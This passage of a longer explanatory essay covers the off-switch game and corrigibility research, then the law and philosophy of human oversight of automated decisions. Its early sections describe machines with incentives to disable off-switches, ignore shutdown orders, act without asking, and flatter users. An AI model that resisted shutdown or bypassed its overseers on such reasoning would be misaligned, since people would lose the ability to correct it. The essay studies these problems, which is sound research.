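### The off-switch game

People can correct a wrong goal only if the machine lets them. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the machine's uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

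In their game, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know the value *U* of a possible action to that person. It can act immediately, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person decide. A faultless person approves the action when *U* is positive and stops the machine when *U* is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth the expected value of the larger of *U* and 0:

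E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever the machine expects to be better. Deferring is never worse than either.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.9 to *U* being +10 and 0.1 to *U* being −20. Acting has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7, and stopping has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 9, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The machine does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though it gives the action a 90% chance of being good.

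Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of both good and bad cases, deferring is worth

9 · (1 − *e*) − 2 · *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is less than 7 once *e* exceeds about 18%. The machine is weighing the errors a person would catch against the good actions they would block, as in the break-even condition for costly errors. With the same two values of *U*, the limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident:

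| Machine's estimate of the chance that the action is bad | Highest human error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|
| 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

A machine with no doubt would defer only to a person who never made mistakes. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A machine that doubted everything would be of little use, so designers need its uncertainty to match what it doesn't know.

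The stakes also affect the limit. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% confident that its owner would like a certain hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average and asking a faultless owner first is worth 40.5, so asking is worse than booking immediately if the owner's answers mislead the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time. This limit is low because a bad booking would do little harm, while wrongly rejecting a good one could lose a lot of value.

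These results describe what an ideally rational machine would have reason to do. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the calculations such a machine would make, so we cannot use the game to predict whether a particular model will accept a shutdown order.

### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

A machine that obeys every order will also obey mistaken ones. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an obedient machine with one that infers what a person values from their past orders and then chooses the best action itself. They proved that the best machine of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one if its model of the person is right, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

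Suppose a driver prefers the coast road to the motorway but selects the motorway by mistake one day in ten. An obedient car takes the motorway on those days, while a car that has learned the driver's preference takes the coast road every day.

The result can reverse if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the car's model includes only journey time and cost, and the driver chooses the slower, more expensive coast road to visit a relative. The coast road is worse however the car weighs time against cost, so the car treats the order as a mistake and takes the motorway. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, machines whose models lacked relevant features sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because it made the machines more obedient and they still learned to outperform blindly obedient ones.

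This exception restores the case for supervision. The car can't detect that its model omits the relative, just as the recommendation system's score doesn't show that community well-being is falling. An order that the car can't explain may be the only evidence of the omission, and the car would lose that evidence if it dismissed all such orders as mistakes. It may therefore be worth obeying the driver even if the car is far better at choosing the fastest or cheapest route.

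Milli and colleagues suggest that a machine should obey for a trial period and test how well its model explains the orders. If many orders make no sense under the model, the machine should keep obeying. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until machines have better models of people.

The test can also fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a hypothetical machine that cannot tell a particular good action from a bad one. It sees the person choose what it takes to be one action every time, so it concludes that its model is perfect. After the trial period, it always performs the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, the machine could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

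### A machine certain of the wrong goal

Carey's main objection is that uncertainty helps only if the machine considers the right goal possible. In one of his examples, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

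The faulty machine is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. But both are more than 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. A faulty machine meets the bad outcome in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The good outcomes can't make up for that, since none is worth more than 2. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey.

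If engineers instead build the machine so that it must obey a shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting the machine down if it disobeys. This works only if the machine cannot avoid situations where the person can give that order. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. That incentive is hard to eliminate. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

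Learning can also weaken a machine's reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine has other sources of information about what people want, it may disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, note that this may be fine if the machine has learned correctly. But if it is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate won't change that belief. Neth argues that the problem of specifying the right goal then becomes the problem of giving the machine the right initial beliefs, which is presumably just as hard.

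Freedman and Gleave are less worried about some failures to defer. In their multi-round versions of the game, a machine told to shut down may instead wait and propose something else. It disobeys, but it usually doesn't carry out the action the person has just rejected. They point out that a household robot that asked permission before touching each sofa cushion would be useless. They would prefer a machine that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, which is not the case when it has a blind spot like KataGo's.

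### When the machine knows something the person does not

Even a machine with the right goal and a faultless supervisor may have a good reason not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a machine that has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

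| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best by refusing on the old version and approving on the new one, for an average of 1. If the machine asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code immediately, the average rises to 1.75. But if the machine could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. So when a full explanation is possible, explaining the action is better than bypassing the person. Garber and colleagues also found that allowing only limited communication can make the machine defer less.

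A supervisor may struggle to tell a machine with useful private information from one with the wrong goal, because both may act without asking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes machines that put deference strictly ahead of their task, so that no expected benefit would justify bypassing a person. Its guarantee allows for small errors in what the machine learns, but not for one as large as a reversed sign in the deference goal.

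Such a machine would lose 0.75 points per decision in the file example, compared with one that sometimes acts alone. If it had a one-in-100 chance of having the wrong goal, and asking always prevented the resulting harm, this loss would be justified when the harm exceeded about 75 points. The harm from deleting files probably wouldn't be that large, but the harm from an irreversible action might be.

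*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines a further problem that arises when there are several machines. Suppose two rival countries each have a system that would normally wait for approval. If each system predicts that the other will act first, waiting becomes a disadvantage and both may act without permission.

### People who misjudge their own interests

The calculation with *e* treats human mistakes as random, but people can also be consistently wrong about their own interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either an AI model that tended to endorse their behaviour or one that did not. People who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship,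 yet they rated its answers about 9% higher and trusted it more.

A supervisor with the same preference might approve flattering answers almost every time. A machine that inferred people's values from their approval would learn to flatter them, and asking for approval more often would only reinforce the flattery. The experiment shows that people can approve of answers that don't benefit them, but it measured their intentions after only one conversation, so it can't show how much lasting harm flattery does.

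This is a stronger objection to relying on a user's immediate approval than to human supervision in general. A machine that overruled people for their own good would still need a standard for what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses who has the standing to set one, whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination. In the OpenAI case, the company already had written principles that discouraged flattery, and some of its expert testers had doubts that the trial users did not share. The best supervisor of a machine's goals may therefore be someone other than the person using it.

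## Responsibility, the right to a human decision, and the law

The arguments for supervision so far depend on the supervisor improving the results, by catching errors or correcting a wrong goal. Other arguments would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, finds two in the literature: oversight makes a person accountable, and it brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Defenders of supervision also argue that people must be able to contest decisions about themselves, and that a machine should never decide to punish or kill.

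### Someone to answer for the decision

A machine with a perfect record could still harm someone, and it could not pay damages or go to prison. Correct decisions need defending too. For example, an official who lawfully evicts a family may have to explain to them, or to a court, why the eviction was right. If a machine makes the decision and nobody takes responsibility for it, the family has no one to question.

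The best objection is that somebody can be responsible without supervising each decision. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody was watching when it failed. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some forms of liability require only simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The law could therefore make a hospital pay for its software's errors without requiring a doctor to check each result. If a doctor did check them, it would be unfair to punish the doctor for an error they had no real chance of preventing.

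Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest operator still gets the blame for an accident they had little control over. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down before the impact, and the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser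 charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

Vasquez's job was to watch the road, so it was reasonable to assign the driver some of the blame. But Uber had chosen to rely on a person staying alert while a machine drove, which people do badly, and had switched off a system that might have stopped the car.

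The design can also contribute to the operators' mistakes. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish adds that certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, after which only the pilot can be at fault.

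Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the public heard of these accidents only after months of investigation, whereas reporters covered the Uber crash immediately. The comparison also suggests that operators are most at risk of blame when they have just enough control to look responsible, as supervisors do when they approve a machine's decisions without time to examine them.

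### The right to contest a decision

A system's accuracy over many decisions does not settle a person's challenge to one of them. Suppose a benefits office's software applies the rules without error and refuses a claimant because of her savings. She may argue that the money belongs to her sister, or that the rule is unjust. Showing that the software applied the rule correctly would not refute either argument. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, links human judgement to individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits. A statistical system instead bases its decisions about a person on what similar people have done.

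The best objection is that human reviewers also generalise, less openly than machines and often less accurately. The weaker bail judges, for example, gave more weight to race than the better ones. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better. But such a machine still cannot decide whether the rule it applies is fair.

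A right to contest also has a practical advantage over checking every decision. The reviewer sees only disputed cases, and the person who complains often supplies a fact the machine lacked. Human judgement is most likely to improve on a machine's when it has such a fact. But a right to contest misses some errors, because people complain only about decisions they believe have harmed them. Borrowers don't appeal against loans they should have been refused, and a woman whose cancer the software missed doesn't know she has anything to contest.

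### When a human signature is not enough

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains a right of this kind. The version that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal effects on them or affected them in a similarly significant way. A company could make such a decision only if a contract required it, a law with suitable safeguards authorised it, or the person explicitly consented. Even then, the person could obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

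The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The case concerned something similar. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

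The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it. The ruling treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody complains.

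Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The test is therefore how people use the machine's output, and a bank employee's formal power to reject it is not decisive. But the CJEU did not say how often a lender must depart from the score for the decision to count as the lender's own.

How often reviewers override a score would be hard to interpret, because careful and careless reviewers alike would rarely disagree with a very accurate one. A bank that wanted to prove its staff were making the decisions might push them to override the score more often, which could make its decisions worse. A better test would be whether the reviewer has information besides the score, enough time to use it, and the authority to reach a different result.

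### Decisions that may need a human judge

Some people believe that a machine should never make certain decisions, however well it makes them. On this view, the judge in a criminal trial condemns a wrong on behalf of the community, and a machine would not be condemning anything even if it chose the right sentence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar position on autonomous weapons. The Holy See, among others, holds that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a human being lives or dies, no matter how advanced the technology is.

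The strongest objection to the principle is that following it could kill more bystanders. Suppose that in a hundred similar attacks, human crews would kill 20 bystanders and a machine would kill 10. Insisting on human crews would then lead to ten more deaths. Someone who holds the principle absolutely must accept those deaths, and no experiment can show whether they are right. The principle also supports less than it first appears to, because it is a reason for a person to make the decision, but not for a person to approve a machine's choice after a few seconds' thought.

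Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the last point about "meaningful human control", a principle that campaigners and governments use in debates about weapons. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions for control:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its operators, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
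- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it.

They illustrate tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers but relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identified soldiers in a similar way could perform perfectly in tests without responding to its commanders' reason for attacking.

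Tracing means basing responsibility for an outcome on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, the person responsible for a weapon's action may be a commander or designer who made a choice months earlier.

On this account, human approval of a system's individual decisions is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The philosophers acknowledge that a system under such control can still serve bad ends. The main practical difficulty is an undiscovered blind spot like KataGo's, where the system stops tracking what people care about and nobody understands it well enough to notice. An official could then trace the failure only to the people who decided to use a system whose limits they did not know. They may be the right people to hold responsible, but holding them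 responsible gives an engineer no way to confirm beforehand that both conditions hold.

### Weapons, nuclear launch and the British call for control

US policy on autonomous weapons is more loosely worded. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships can be exempt. The directive therefore allows the human role to consist mostly of decisions made in advance.

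Commitments on nuclear weapons are stricter about the human role. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. Neither commitment is a treaty or gives one country a way to check another's command system.

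Control over the launch decision is also not enough if a machine supplies a false warning. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* went further and promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, though a later administration can replace the review. Stanislav Petrov's role was to inform a launch decision, because he judged a warning and had no power to launch anything.

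On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, applied the principle to AI in general. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, with four guardrails:

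- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This is a political aim, not yet an agreement. The first guardrail assumes that people can recognise when a system is going wrong (premise 4), though it would not require a person to approve every decision. That assumption is doubtful for the most advanced systems. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

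### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains much more detailed rules. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that banks use to assess whether people can repay a loan. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. The requirements below follow the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and the last column gives the main difficulty with each:

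| Paragraph | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | A supervisor may add errors as well as remove them |
| 3 | Measures suit the risk, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The provider doesn't control the deployer's staffing or workload |
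| 4(a) | Supervisors can understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Nobody can explain a blind spot that nobody has found |
| 4(b) | Supervisors can remain aware of automation bias | Awareness may not change behaviour |
| 4(c) | Supervisors can interpret the output correctly | Explanations often fail to improve decisions |
| 4(d) | Supervisors can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | They can also override correct output |
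| 4(e) | Supervisors can intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Some tasks have no safe stopping point |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Both may make the same mistake |

EU or national law can waive the last requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. A false match in these fields can do great harm, for instance by leading to an arrest.

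Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and its drafting history doesn't explain why. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act gives the duty to address it to the wrong party. The provider must enable supervisors to be aware of the bias, but much of its cause lies in the deployer's workplace. For example, a provider can display a warning on the screen while the deployer gives each employee 400 cases a day. The Act also requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, not that they avoid it, and experiments give little reason to expect a warning alone to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for complying with the Act refer to current research on the bias.

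Companies do not have to comply yet. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those that form part of products covered by other EU safety laws. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

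### Rules that people cannot carry out

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the main criticism of such laws. It examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. Promising that a person will make the final decision reassures the public and lets agencies and their vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

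Green cites the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge in Wisconsin had seen a risk score from a commercial program. Loomis could not examine how the program worked. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not treat the score as decisive. The court thus treated the judge's discretion as a reason to permit a program whose workings the defendant could not challenge. If judges cannot tell when a score is wrong, their discretion gives defendants little of the protection the court relied on.

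Defenders of human supervision can reply that an imperfect check is better than none, and that removing the person would not make the algorithm fairer. This argument fails where the supervisor adds more errors than they remove, or where an agency adopts a system it would have rejected without the promise of supervision.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed supervision works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For instance, a city planning to let bail judges overrule an algorithm would have to compare their decisions with the algorithm's before making the arrangement permanent. If 90% of the judges did worse, as Angelova and colleagues estimated, the city could not defend the arrangement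 as a way to reduce misconduct. It would have to limit the overrides, give up the algorithm, or argue openly that having a judge decide is worth the extra misconduct.

Such a test is much more demanding than Article 14, though a regulator could read "effectively" in the article's first paragraph as requiring some evidence. A trial on ordinary cases would still reveal little about undiscovered blind spots, and voters may approve a system that treats a minority badly. Green's proposal also covers only government algorithms, so a private lender or hospital would need a separate rule.

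An agency that justifies human supervision by the right to contest a decision should have to show that its reviewers decide appeals correctly when given new facts. It could submit test appeals that each contain a decisive new fact, such as proof that the claimant's savings belong to her sister, and count how many the reviewers get right. It could also include appeals with no merit, to check that the reviewers aren't granting every appeal.
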